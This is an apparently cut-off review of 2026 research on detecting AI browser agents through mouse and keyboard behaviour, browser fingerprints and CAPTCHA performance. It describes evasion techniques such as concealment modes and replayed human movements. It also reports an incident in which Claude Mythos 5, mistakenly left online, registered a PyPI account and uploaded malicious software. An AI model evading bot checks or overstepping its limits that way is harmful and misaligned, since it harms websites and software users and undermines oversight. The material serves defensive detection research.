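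Agents' mouse data are also sparse. In a typical agent session in Akamai's data, the pointer appears at one point, moves to another and clicks, without the wandering and backtracking of a person. Because this gives a detector few events to analyze, Akamai's researchers used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which relates each event in a sequence to every other. They compare mouse events to words, since one word reveals little about who wrote a sentence but the choice and rhythm of several can reveal a lot.

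The people this detector wrongly flagged tended to be visitors who opened a page, clicked one link and left, because such efficient behavior resembles an agent's. This weakness matters in practice, since many people visit a page for just one link. Akamai sells bot protection, so its account of the weakness is more persuasive than a claim of success would be. Its researchers expect that adding the timing of events to the model would correct some of these errors.

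### Which model is behind the agent?

If the pauses depend on the language model, a site's operator might be able to use them to identify which model is visiting. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Known By Their Actions* with 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several smaller ones that anyone can download. They were concerned about security, because an operator who knows the model can choose hidden instructions known to mislead it.

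Each model tried to answer 600 questions from Wikipedia and find 450 products on Amazon. The same software passed every model's choices to the browser, so differences in behaviour had to come from the models or the computers running them. A script recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes. The researchers summarised each session in 41 measures and trained a classifier on half the tasks to identify the model.

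The headline F1 score of up to 0.96 is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The average across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The lowest score was 0.45, for the small model GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets.

Timing contributed most, especially how much the intervals between events varied, the average time between clicks, and the delay before the first action. The choice of actions also helped. In a smaller test with three models, a classifier without timing data still scored about 0.7, compared with 0.33 for guessing. It used measures such as where the model clicked, how far it scrolled and how often it followed links.

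Across all 14 models, there was no significant correlation between accuracy and how easy a model was to identify, although some accurate models were harder to identify than weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88 percent of one set of questions correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model built for operating screens, answered 3 percent correctly and was identified with a score of 0.90. The overall result suggests that agents won't necessarily lose their distinctive habits as they get better at their tasks. However, the researchers assumed that every visitor was already known to be an agent, and they tested no human visitors, so the scores don't show how well a site could distinguish agents from people.

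### How much a site has to see

Behavioural evidence takes time to build up. When Lugoloobi and colleagues gave their classifier only the first 10 events of a session, its average F1 score was 0.27. It rose to 0.56 after 50 events and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. In *FP-Agent*, the score from behaviour alone stopped improving after about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished the task.

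Technical data are available sooner than behavioural data. The Davis classifier needed only about a minute when it could also use the browser fingerprint. In the Amherst test, network data were more useful than behaviour for the first few requests, after which behaviour became just as useful. With all the evidence combined, the F1 score passed 0.6 after three requests. A site that wants to stop an agent before it reaches the checkout therefore can't rely on behaviour alone, even if behaviour is the most accurate evidence in the end.

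### New tasks, new people and new agents

The near-perfect scores come from tests in which the classifier had already seen the same agents doing the same tasks. When the Davis researchers trained it on two of their tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score from behaviour fell from 0.9994 to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on the shop and 0.63 on the flight booking. Adding browser fingerprints raised these scores to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents ran in the same environments as in training, which made the fingerprints unusually helpful. The scores also combine two kinds of error, mistaking one agent for another and mistaking an agent for a person. Only the second would matter to a shop that treats all agents alike.

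Identifying the model depended just as much on the setting. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one of two sets of Wikipedia questions and tested it on the other, its score fell from nearly 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.5. Moving the classifier between Wikipedia and Amazon lowered the score to 0.3 or less, and changing the control software lowered it to near chance. Training on several tasks from the same site restored most of the accuracy on that site, so a site would do best to train a detector on its own traffic.

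New agents are also hard to detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier could recognise it as unfamiliar. The AUC was above 0.6 for most models, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite, the model in the headline result, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. A site may therefore miss a new model that it could easily recognise once it had examples.

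These studies tested too few people to show that false alarms are rare. If a detector wrongly flags none of n people, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb for the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. The Davis test used a fifth of the 546 human sessions, or about 109, so even with a perfect result the rate could be nearly 3 percent. For the 30 people in Amherst, the limit is 10 percent. At a shop where one visitor in 100 is an agent, a 3 percent rate would mean about three wrongly flagged people for every agent.

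The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests. The Davis sessions came from only 56 people, all undergraduates, who contributed about ten each. Students probably type and point more quickly and evenly than visitors in general. The study can't show how the classifier would treat a 75-year-old who types with one finger or a screen reader user.

### What Cloudflare's filter caught

The Davis researchers also put their site behind Cloudflare's free bot protection, with both of its AI bot controls switched on, and sent all seven agents to do the tasks. Only Manus failed to get through. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the filter probably recognised it because it identified itself. The filter also blocked some requests from Anthropic's, Perplexity's and OpenAI's servers, but these companies' agents still finished their tasks.

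This is weak evidence that a research classifier beats a commercial product. The researchers trained theirs on thousands of sessions by the same agents on the same site, and it only had to label recordings. Cloudflare's filter had to work on an unfamiliar site, where blocking too freely would have annoyed real customers. The researchers also tested only Cloudflare's free plan. The result does show that a site owner who ticked a box to block AI bots in early 2026 would have let most agents in.

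Cloudflare has since added a product that detects bots by analysing how visitors behave over a whole session. Elmore (2026) announced it in July in *Introducing Precursor*. Agents also change over time. For example, ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed several times during the Davis study, probably because OpenAI was updating the product.

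## Do detectors recognise the behaviour or the software behind it?

The classifier in *FP-Agent* recognised seven agents almost perfectly from features the paper classed as behaviour. But much of that behaviour came from the software that carries out an agent's clicks and key presses. For example, Browser Use's software, rather than a language model, sets the 10 milliseconds between pressing and releasing a key.

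### Separating the software from the agent

When an agent clicks "register" on the ticket shop's page, its language model chooses the button and its control software produces the click. Any automation trace therefore comes from the software, and a mistaken choice of button comes from the model.

A sign is probably a trace of the control software if it would disappear when the same model ran under different software, and it probably comes from the model if it would change when a different model ran under the same software. By this test, a pointer that jumps straight to the button is a trace, while putting a surname in the wrong box because of a misread label is the agent's own error. Pauses between actions are harder to classify because they depend on how long the model takes to answer, how busy its servers are and how long the control software waits for a page to load.

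Lugoloobi and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They could tell models apart when all of them used the same control software, so models do leave signs of their own. The classifier nearly failed after the software changed, but these signs may have changed form rather than disappeared.

A trace of the control software can be very strong evidence while it lasts. No finger releases a key after one millisecond, so a detector that looks for such key presses will rarely flag a person by mistake. But a developer can remove the trace, perhaps unintentionally, by switching to a different control program. The detector would then stop working, even though the agent would still make the same decisions and mistakes. Signs of how an agent reads a page are more likely to survive such a switch, though a new model could change them.

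A trace is also weak evidence of what is using the browser. A shop's own testing script may leave the same trace as an AI agent, because both may use the same program to control the browser.

### Agents as a third kind of visitor

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of sign a detector relies on. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and the security company Kontext, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers. The ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in, following links on Wikipedia and dragging an object across a page.

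The human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse. The researchers simulated the third group, 5,000 traditional bots, by drawing numbers from distributions they had chosen. Some of these bots produced no mouse or keyboard activity, some moved crudely, and some were designed to overlap with human behaviour.

The first experiment used detectors that knew only two labels, human and bot. The researchers trained four types of model on people and simulated bots, then showed them the agents:

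| Type of model | Agents passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a transformer for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest, in which many decision trees vote | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, in which each decision tree corrects the ones before it | 0% |

They then added a third label, "agent", and trained three types of model on examples of all three groups, ten times each. In the test data, none of the 30 detectors missed an agent or mistook a person or simulated bot for one. Their only errors were between people and simulated bots. Depending on the model, they labelled between 0.7 and 1.5 percent of people as bots.

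Choudhary and colleagues attribute the original gap to the labels, arguing that a detector with only two cannot represent a visitor that is neither a person nor a traditional bot. The experiment does not fully support this explanation, because XGBoost had the same two labels and caught every agent. The third label also came with examples of agents, which the first four detectors had never seen, and Acien and colleagues had already found that a mouse detector did far better after training on fakes as well as people. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a two-label detector would catch agents if its training data included them as bots.

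The third label is still useful to a site that wants to treat agents and other bots differently. The ticket shop might admit an agent that a customer sent to buy a seat but refuse a program that copies its prices. The new examples may have mattered more than the new label if the aim is only to catch agents.

### Replayed human movements did not help

The second experiment tested the three-label detectors against five levels of imitation. At the first level, the agent did not imitate humans. At the second, simple rules gave it curved pointer paths and irregular pauses. At the third, a neural network trained on human movements produced the paths, and the fourth level added tremor and human-like timing. At the fifth, the software replayed recordings of real people's movements, without the pauses normally caused by the model's processing.

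Recall was 100 percent at every level. The detectors had trained on most of the 1,025 unmodified sessions, so the other 1,274 are the better test. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the detectors might miss up to 0.2 percent of such imitations, or 0.6 percent for the 524 replays alone. The researchers' range is much narrower because they count each session ten times, once for every round of training.

Imitation failed because it changed only the pointer's path and timing. A real mouse reports a stream of positions leading up to a click, as well as how far its scroll wheel has turned. Playwright did not produce these data the way a mouse does. Even in the replays, the final click arrived without the movement that should have preceded it. The page also scrolled at very regular intervals without any wheel turning.

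Missing events can reverse the result one might expect from a measure. One measure was the share of clicks that came just after the pointer had jumped a long way in under 50 milliseconds. People scored about 5 percent, while every unmodified agent session scored zero because the agents' pointer events were too sparse for anything to count as a jump.

This also weakens the researchers' criticism of XGBoost. They call its success coincidental because it relied on the absence of scrolls and pointer movements rather than on anything specific to agents, but the three-label detectors relied on much the same absences.

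### Two measures were nearly enough

To find out how little a site needs to record, the researchers trained 9,401 classifiers, one for every combination of up to five of their 17 behavioural measures. Two measures, the number of pointer movements per second and how much the length of a click varied, were enough to catch every agent at every level of imitation without labelling anyone else as an agent. Replacing the second measure with the share of clicks after a jump worked almost as well, with a precision of 99.4 percent. The researchers also started from all 17 measures and removed one at a time. Removing any one made little difference because the others provided much of the same information.

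According to the researchers' description of the search, every combination also included seven yes-or-no properties of the session, such as whether it contained any scrolling and whether the browser's standard automation property was "true". These properties may therefore have contributed to the results attributed to the two measures.

A classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path reached 100 percent recall, but it did so by labelling every visitor an agent. Its precision was 33 percent, the share of agents in the data.

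The researchers expected an agent's rhythm of pauses and bursts to help identify it, but the four measures they designed to capture that rhythm turned out to be unnecessary. They concluded that their detector recognises "automation pipelines" rather than how an agent thinks. None of the 17 measures recorded errors or corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent's mistakes would have helped to detect it.

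The pauses may still be informative. A detector may make little use of them when a more obvious sign is available, and the researchers do not report how well the four pause measures worked on their own. Timing was the most useful evidence in Lugoloobi and colleagues' test when the control software was held constant.

### How far the Munich result reaches

All the agent sessions used one family of models, Claude, and one control program. Playwright, Puppeteer and some versions of Selenium can all control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, so Choudhary and colleagues expect them to leave similar traces, but they know of no study that has checked. They also expect their detector to miss agents that send input another way, such as through the operating system. Some current agents already do this because their makers want them to operate the whole computer, not only a browser.

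The simulated bots matter less for the main result, the comparison between people and agents, because it used real recordings of both. They affect how well the detectors told people from bots.

Those recordings are a bigger problem because the people and the agents did different tasks. The people solved CAPTCHAs and never typed or scrolled, while the agents filled in forms and read long pages. A detector could have learned that anyone who types is an agent. The researchers tested for this by removing every measure of typing or scrolling, and the detectors still caught every agent at every level.

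The two groups' data also came from different recording systems, a difference that test could not remove. The CAPTCHA collection sampled the pointer at fixed intervals, typically 240 times a second, while the researchers logged the agents' events as the browser reported them. The number of pointer movements per second, one of the two decisive measures, could therefore partly reflect how the pointer was recorded. The Davis researchers avoided this problem by giving people and agents the same tasks on the same site, and they too found that an agent's pointer jumped to its target. The trace is therefore probably real, but the perfect scores may overstate the detector's accuracy.

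The people in the collection all used a mouse. A tap on a phone also has no pointer path before it, so the ticket shop could not apply the same rule to mobile visitors.

### When hiding creates a contradiction

The replayed movements gave an agent away because they didn't fit the rest of the record, and technical data can give one away in the same manner. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) studied technical data rather than behaviour. They set up test sites with different defences and, in January and February 2026, sent six AI agents and six older kinds of program to visit them. They also visited the sites themselves. In total they recorded 1,383 visits, each with data on the network connection and the browser.

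Some of the agents offer a mode meant to make them harder to detect, and the researchers could compare visits with and without it for two of them. Google's invisible scoring system, reCAPTCHA v3, accepted both agents in their ordinary versions and rejected them whenever concealment was on. However, concealment did get one of the agents past a different defence.

For one agent, contradictions are a plausible explanation. Its requests named an older browser version than the one a script on the page could read. With concealment on, it also claimed to have arrived from another website and reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in the web standard. Each change replaced an ordinary value with one that didn't fit the others. A real browser's properties fit together because they all come from the same program on the same device.

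The results for the other agent support this idea less strongly. Its concealed version connected from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation, while its ordinary version mostly used addresses that looked like home connections. That difference alone could explain why Google's scoring rejected the concealed version. The researchers' own classifier found hardly any difference between the two versions' browser fingerprints.

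To see how much each kind of evidence contributed, Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which program, or whether a person, had made a visit:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 0.454 |
| IP address and network provider | 0.596 |
| Both of these | 0.806 |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.931 |
| All of the above | 0.993 |

So a classifier with no behavioural data could identify nearly every visitor. This seems to conflict with the Davis test, where browser fingerprints were much less reliable, but the difference may be due to the visitors. All the human visits in the French study came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, in Chrome or Firefox, and the classifier could use the IP address as evidence. It may have partly learned where and how the researchers ran each experiment. A shop's customers use thousands of different devices, and the study can't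 show how many of them would look like agents. The study also found that agents on a user's own computer are harder to identify than agents on remote servers. That finding is more likely to hold generally, and the Davis results agree with it.

Every program in the study left identifiable signs, but the defences didn't always act on them. Two of the six agents completed the form on every protected site. A contradiction helps a site only if its filter checks for it, and the agent's developer can correct it once somebody points it out.

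### Cloudflare's check on a whole session

Precursor, which Cloudflare announced in July 2026, looks for contradictions in behaviour. Cloudflare adds a script to a customer's pages as it delivers them to visitors. The script records pointer movements, the timing of key presses (but not which keys), moves into and out of form fields, and whether the page is visible, and sends these records to Cloudflare's servers in batches.

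On the servers, small programs examine the records, each looking for particular signs, and compare one kind of data with another. One check is whether the amount of pointer activity fits the time the page was visible. Another is whether keys were pressed only while a text field was selected. If an agent filled in the ticket shop's form and the script recorded typing while no field was selected, the typing could still be suspicious even with a perfectly human rhythm.

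The evidence accumulates over the session, even if the visitor reloads the page, and adjusts the visitor's bot score. The site's owner can set Precursor to only observe, or to require visitors without a verified session to pass a challenge.

By the thought experiment above, typing with no field selected is a trace of automation. Elmore also gives examples that concern the human body, such as the arc of a hand pivoting at the wrist, the delay between seeing a checkbox and clicking it, and tremor. Precursor therefore seems to use both kinds of evidence, but Cloudflare doesn't publish how much weight it gives each.

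The announcement uses two recordings to show how people and bots differ. In one, a person moves the pointer along a wandering path, overshoots and corrects. In the other, a program moves the pointer in straight lines at a constant speed and keeps returning to the same spot. An older kind of bot behaves this way. The agents in the Davis test left no path between clicks, so the comparison is of little use for understanding them.

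Elmore claims that data from a whole session make detection more precise and spare real visitors unnecessary interruptions. Elmore also claims that consistent human behaviour over a session is hard to fake, even for bots that look plausible for a few seconds. The announcement gives no recall, false positive rate or comparison with Turnstile, Cloudflare's existing check.

Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier improved as a session went on, but their test included no human visitors, so it can't show that longer observation prevents false alarms. Longer observation also doesn't help with people who click one link and leave. Sessions that a customer begins and an agent finishes are a further difficulty, which Elmore doesn't discuss. Several minutes of human movement could make the agent's part look more trustworthy than it should.

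### Do products that use behaviour catch more?

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares products that use behavioural data with products that mostly don't, which is one way to find out whether such data help in practice. It covers five products, including Proof of Human, which Roundtable sells.

The company's two founders sent 150 automated visits to each product. The visitors did five tasks: signing up for an account, answering a survey, writing a review, unlocking an article and taking part in a psychological experiment. A third of the visits came from simple scripts, a third from tools that take over a person's own browser, and a third from AI agents. The products caught between 33 and 87 percent of the visits. Proof of Human came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. FingerprintJS Pro, which identifies devices, and Turnstile came last.

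Roundtable explains that the first three analyse both behaviour and the device, while the last two depend mainly on the device and the network. The ranking fits this explanation, but the five products differ in many other ways, including how strict they are. A better test would compare one product's recall with the behavioural data switched on and off. Even when a product collects behavioural data, its score may mostly reflect something else. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that some scores followed the history of the visitor's account and browser more than anything the visitor did.

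The rule for counting a detection also affected the ranking. hCaptcha shows a puzzle when its checks are inconclusive, and Roundtable counted each puzzle as a detection unless the AI agent solved it. Many agents refused to try, but most could easily solve the puzzles when they did, so Roundtable describes hCaptcha's result as an upper limit.

The benchmark's most serious gap is that it included no people, as Roundtable acknowledges, so it has no false positive rate. A product that labelled every visitor an agent, as the Munich classifier did with everyone in its test, would have come first with 100 percent. A more recent test by another seller, Resemble AI, has the same gap. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports that six rival tools caught between 3.1 and 14.8 percent of Resemble AI's disguised agents, while Resemble AI's own product caught at least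 98.8 percent. The company did not publish the number of visits or how often its product flags a person.

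## Do AI agents fail the tasks people pass, or make different mistakes on them?

Most of the AI agents that tried hCaptcha's puzzles in Roundtable's benchmark solved them easily. Websites still fall back on puzzles, so it matters which ones agents get wrong. How a visitor reaches an answer may matter more, because a person and an agent can give the same answer after quite different clicks and mistakes.

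### Knowing the answer but missing the spot

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, gave 378 CAPTCHAs of 18 types to seven configurations of models current in late 2025: GPT-5, two settings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 2.5, and Qwen3-VL. The models received the picture and the instruction and replied with an answer, such as a number or a point in the picture, without operating a browser.

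On eleven types, the models' average success rate was above 40 percent. Most of these puzzles depend on recognising something, such as which squares contain a fox. Six types stayed below 20 percent:

- adding up the dots on a set of dice
- clicking icons in a given order
- placing a dot at the end of a winding path
- clicking the largest of several outlined areas
- rotating an object to match a direction
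- selecting the patches of a 5 × 5 grid that contain an object

GPT-5 often described a sensible method and then gave an answer that didn't fit it. It described following a path to its end, but placed the dot more than 700 pixels away. It named icons in the right order, but clicked 40 to 300 pixels off target. It answered 92 for one set of dice that added up to 69. In the four dice failures the researchers examined closely, its total was always too high, by 9 to 26. A person who overlooked a die would probably give a total that was too low, and by a smaller amount.

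Wang and colleagues used these weaknesses to redesign an easy puzzle. The visitor had to click within 15 pixels of each of an animal's visible eyes, instead of choosing the squares that show the animal. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95 percent to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from over 90 percent to 23 percent. The researchers argue that people would find the new puzzle natural, but they didn't test it on anyone, and on a phone an eye may be smaller than a fingertip.

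*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that had to operate the puzzle themselves. Each model saw the page, clicked or dragged, saw the result, and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or attempts. This table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. For the last column, the researchers also checked whether the recorded actions were a plausible way of reaching the answer.

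| Puzzle | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type out distorted text | 85 | 100 | – |
| Drag a jigsaw piece into place | 56 | 98 | 30 |
| Move a slider to close a gap | 54 | 98 | 10 |
| Solve a logic or arithmetic problem | 53 | 96 | – |
| Select all images of a category | 47 | 98 | 21 |
| Choose the missing patch of an image | 45 | 98 | 40 |
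| Click objects in a photo in order | 43 | 97 | 9 |
| Arrange five pieces in a row | 38 | 63 | 60 |
| Swap tiles to restore an image | 25 | 97 | 0 |
| Click icons in order | 21 | 56 | 20 |

Across the ten types, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 90 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 percent and GPT-5.4 70 percent, while the weakest model, Qwen-Max, solved 9 percent. Clicking icons in order was the hardest type on average and was also among the hardest in COGNITION. When the researchers made five of the types harder, for example by requiring more exact alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 62 percent and GPT-5.4 solved 37 percent.

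Small differences between these scores mean little. GPT-5.4's score on the slider rose from 69 to 100 percent when the researchers surrounded the puzzle with distracting material, which should have made it harder. Song and colleagues report no human scores for comparison, and their limit of 20 minutes per puzzle was far longer than a real site would allow.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced every model of theirs that either study tested. The best average was 61 percent in COGNITION and 90 percent in HLL, which tested newer models. The studies used different puzzles, so these figures don't measure progress exactly, but a list from either study of puzzles that AI can't solve is probably out of date.

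### Newer models on questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models included GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which were among the strongest available when the results appeared in November 2026. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try.

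The researchers also measured consistency using the questions' 136 groups of four close variants. A model passed a group only if it answered each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models passed 86 percent of the groups on average. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would pass only 61 percent (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial puzzle, which drew 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined.

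About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 short visual questions designed to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models' visual perception.

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each group, using only pen and paper. They were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the best models. The researchers had already discarded every question that more than one of the four got wrong, which raised the human score from 80.3 percent. The selection also put the models at a disadvantage, because it kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong. The comparison is therefore rough, but it doesn't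 suggest that people are still more accurate overall.

Different questions were hard for people and models. People were least accurate on symbols, arithmetic and rules (76 percent) and most accurate on pictures (84 percent), whereas the models' accuracy ranged from 98 percent on symbols, arithmetic and rules to 83 percent on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

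The wrong answers themselves are less distinctive. Forty percent of the models' wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element, as a careless person's might be. Models sometimes accepted a false premise, but people did too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. A site would therefore learn more from which questions a visitor gets wrong than from how wrong the answers are. It would have to ask several questions, and each takes a person about a minute.

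### The CAPTCHA that held up Claude Mythos 5

A strong model can still get stuck on a single puzzle. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. In one, the testers told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. As part of the exercise, the model tried to register an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

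*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model's attempt at the CAPTCHA on the registration page. The model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, changing its choice, until the challenge expired and it had to start again. It also had trouble recognising that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the model was stumped, but according to Anthropic's assessment, it went on to register an account and upload malicious software.

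Schneier contrasts this episode with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of a game made of mock CAPTCHAs. Both could easily be true, since they concern different models and puzzles, and neither gives a success rate. The Anthropic episode shows why a time limit matters. With 20 minutes, as in HLL, the model might have settled on an answer, but a real site withdraws the question much sooner. People with slow hands or poor eyesight may also run out of time.

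### What a right answer is still worth

Suppose the ticket shop asked each visitor one question like those in *Humanity's First Exam* and turned away everyone who got it wrong. At the accuracies Kelly and colleagues measured, it would turn away about 9 in 100 people but only 2 in 100 agents running GPT-6.2 Astra. Passing would then be very slight evidence that the visitor was an agent. The question would not meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, which requires people to pass more often than programs.

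Accuracy can still help separate people from weaker models, which a bot's owner may prefer because they are cheaper. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, got 69 percent right on a single try. The shop would turn away only about 31 of every 100 agents using this model, along with the same 9 of every 100 people.

Puzzles that require exact pointing, counting or a fixed order of clicks are the best remaining candidates for a test based on accuracy. COGNITION and HLL tested these puzzles only on models that their makers have since replaced, and *Humanity's First Exam* involved no clicking, so it can't show whether newer models do better on them. Neither COGNITION nor HLL tested people on the same puzzles, which matters because a puzzle that every agent fails is of little use if a tenth of customers fail it too.

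### When the answer is right but the actions are not

In HLL, checking the actions as well as the answer lowered scores on the eight types of puzzle with such a check. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88 to 24 percent, going from the best of these three models to the worst, while GPT-5.4 fell from 66 to 26 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71 to 45 percent.

The checks varied with the puzzle. The record had to show a continuous drag rather than a jump on the slider and the jigsaw. When a visitor clicked several targets, the clicks couldn't all land at suspiciously similar points relative to each target's centre. Each move on the board and the tile puzzle had to be legal. Visitors also failed some puzzles if they kept repeating the same wrong selection.

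Part of the drop probably comes from the control software rather than the model. A drag that jumps is a trace of automation, like the jumping pointers in the Davis test. When the check was on game moves instead of the pointer's path, scores sometimes hardly changed. On the board, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 63 to 60 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88 to 90 percent. The tile puzzle doesn't fit this explanation. Its check was also on legal moves, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97 percent to zero, while GPT-5.4 rose from 37 to 50 percent.

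Song and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and report no test of how many people would break them. An irritated person who clicks the same wrong picture three times could also fail. To find out whether the way someone solves a task distinguishes people from agents, researchers have to record both groups on the same tasks.

### Thirty short tasks

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, used 30 tasks, mostly classic experiments from cognitive psychology. Each had at most ten rounds and took less than a minute. The tasks included remembering digits, judging whether a rotated shape is a mirror image, naming the colour a word is printed in, and choosing between money now and more money later. Two were image-grid CAPTCHAs.

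The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the data from 97. They also ran three agents, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 times each. Each agent received a screenshot and returned a choice or click coordinates, and Playwright then carried out the action on the page.

For each task, the researchers calculated a score, such as the share of correct answers, and several process measures. A process measure describes how someone did a task rather than how well. In a gambling task, for example, one process measure is how often a player switches to a different deck of cards after losing. The team then trained a random forest for each task to tell people from agents. These are the average AUCs:

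| Evidence | 13 tasks with matching scores | 17 tasks with different scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Process measures | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The researchers counted a task's scores as matching if a statistical test found no significant difference between people and agents, so it is no surprise that scores reached only 0.55 on those tasks. On the other 17 tasks, process measures had a much smaller advantage, 0.87 against 0.80. More importantly, process measures worked just as well on the tasks where scores didn't separate people from agents.

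People and agents did about equally well on the two CAPTCHAs, but could be told apart by the order in which they clicked the squares and how often they changed row or column. An image grid could therefore help a site detect agents even if every agent solved it, provided the site recorded the clicks as well as the answer.

An AUC of 0.88 is useful but far too low to justify blocking visitors based on one task. If the suspicion scores of people and agents followed bell curves of equal width, a site that wrongly flagged 2 percent of people would catch only about a third of the agents. A site could set several tasks, but visitors would have to spend longer on them.

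### Two ways to get eight digits wrong

The digit task shows what a human pattern of errors looks like. A participant sees a series of digits and has to repeat it in order. Suppose two visitors to the ticket shop each make two mistakes:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Shown | 5 8 2 9 4 1 7 3 |
| Visitor A | 5 8 2 **4 9** 1 7 3 |
| Visitor B | **6** 8 2 **0** 4 1 7 3 |

Visitors A and B both have six of the eight digits in the right place, so they get the same score. Visitor A remembered every digit but swapped two in the middle. Visitor B got the first digit wrong and included a 6 and a 0, neither of which was in the list.

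Visitor A's mistakes are more typical of human memory. People usually remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, often recall the right items in the wrong order, and do worse as the list gets longer. Rmus and colleagues separately measured accuracy at the start, middle and end of the list, the rate of swaps, the rate of digits that weren't in the list, and how quickly accuracy falls with length.

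Swapping two digits in memory produces an error that looks like the typing slip "teh", but Visitor A may have pressed exactly the keys they intended. The digits alone wouldn't show which had happened. The timing might help, because typists often notice and correct a slip of the finger, but someone who misremembers the digits sees what they meant to type.

An agent may not need to remember anything in a task that tests people's memory. In another of the 30 tasks, people saw coloured squares flash up and disappear, then had to click where one had been. The agents' instructions refer to two pictures, one with the squares and one with the empty canvas. An agent that still has the first picture in its input can look up the position, so it need not show the limits of human memory. It might still misjudge the position, but for the same reasons that it misplaces a dot in a CAPTCHA.

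One series of digits is weak evidence of whether a visitor is a person or an agent, because people sometimes get the first digit wrong too. A visitor completes at most ten rounds and may make only a few mistakes, just as someone filling in a form makes only one or two typos. This helps explain why the classifiers in this study were less accurate than the near-perfect ones in the Davis test, which could use the speed of key presses and pointer jumps.

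### Did people and agents do the same task?

Some of the differences may have come from the instructions. In a task about gathering information, participants saw two rows of five hidden numbers and had to decide which row was higher. People were told that they would lose points for each number they uncovered and that they should keep this loss small. The agents' instructions didn't mention a penalty. An agent that uncovered more numbers than a person may not have known to stop early, unless the penalty was shown on the screen.

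The task of choosing between money now and money later has a similar problem. The researchers told people that there were no right or wrong answers and to choose what they preferred, but told the agents to reason about the trade-off. An agent that consistently followed this instruction would look less human for reasons that have little to do with how it thinks.

The control software may also have contributed. In a few tasks, the process measures describe how the pointer moves, such as how smoothly it follows a moving target. Playwright carried out the agents' actions, so these measures could again reflect automation traces. But in most tasks the measures depend on what the participant chose or got wrong, which different control software wouldn't necessarily change. The study is therefore better evidence than the Munich experiment that agents' decisions, and not only their clicks, differ from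 people's.

Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that sells this kind of detection. A product of the same name came first in Roundtable's benchmark. The company benefits if websites believe that process measures work, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the experiment. However, the authors also tested whether a model could learn to imitate the human patterns, and published results that are awkward for a company that sells detection.

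### What training on human behaviour changed

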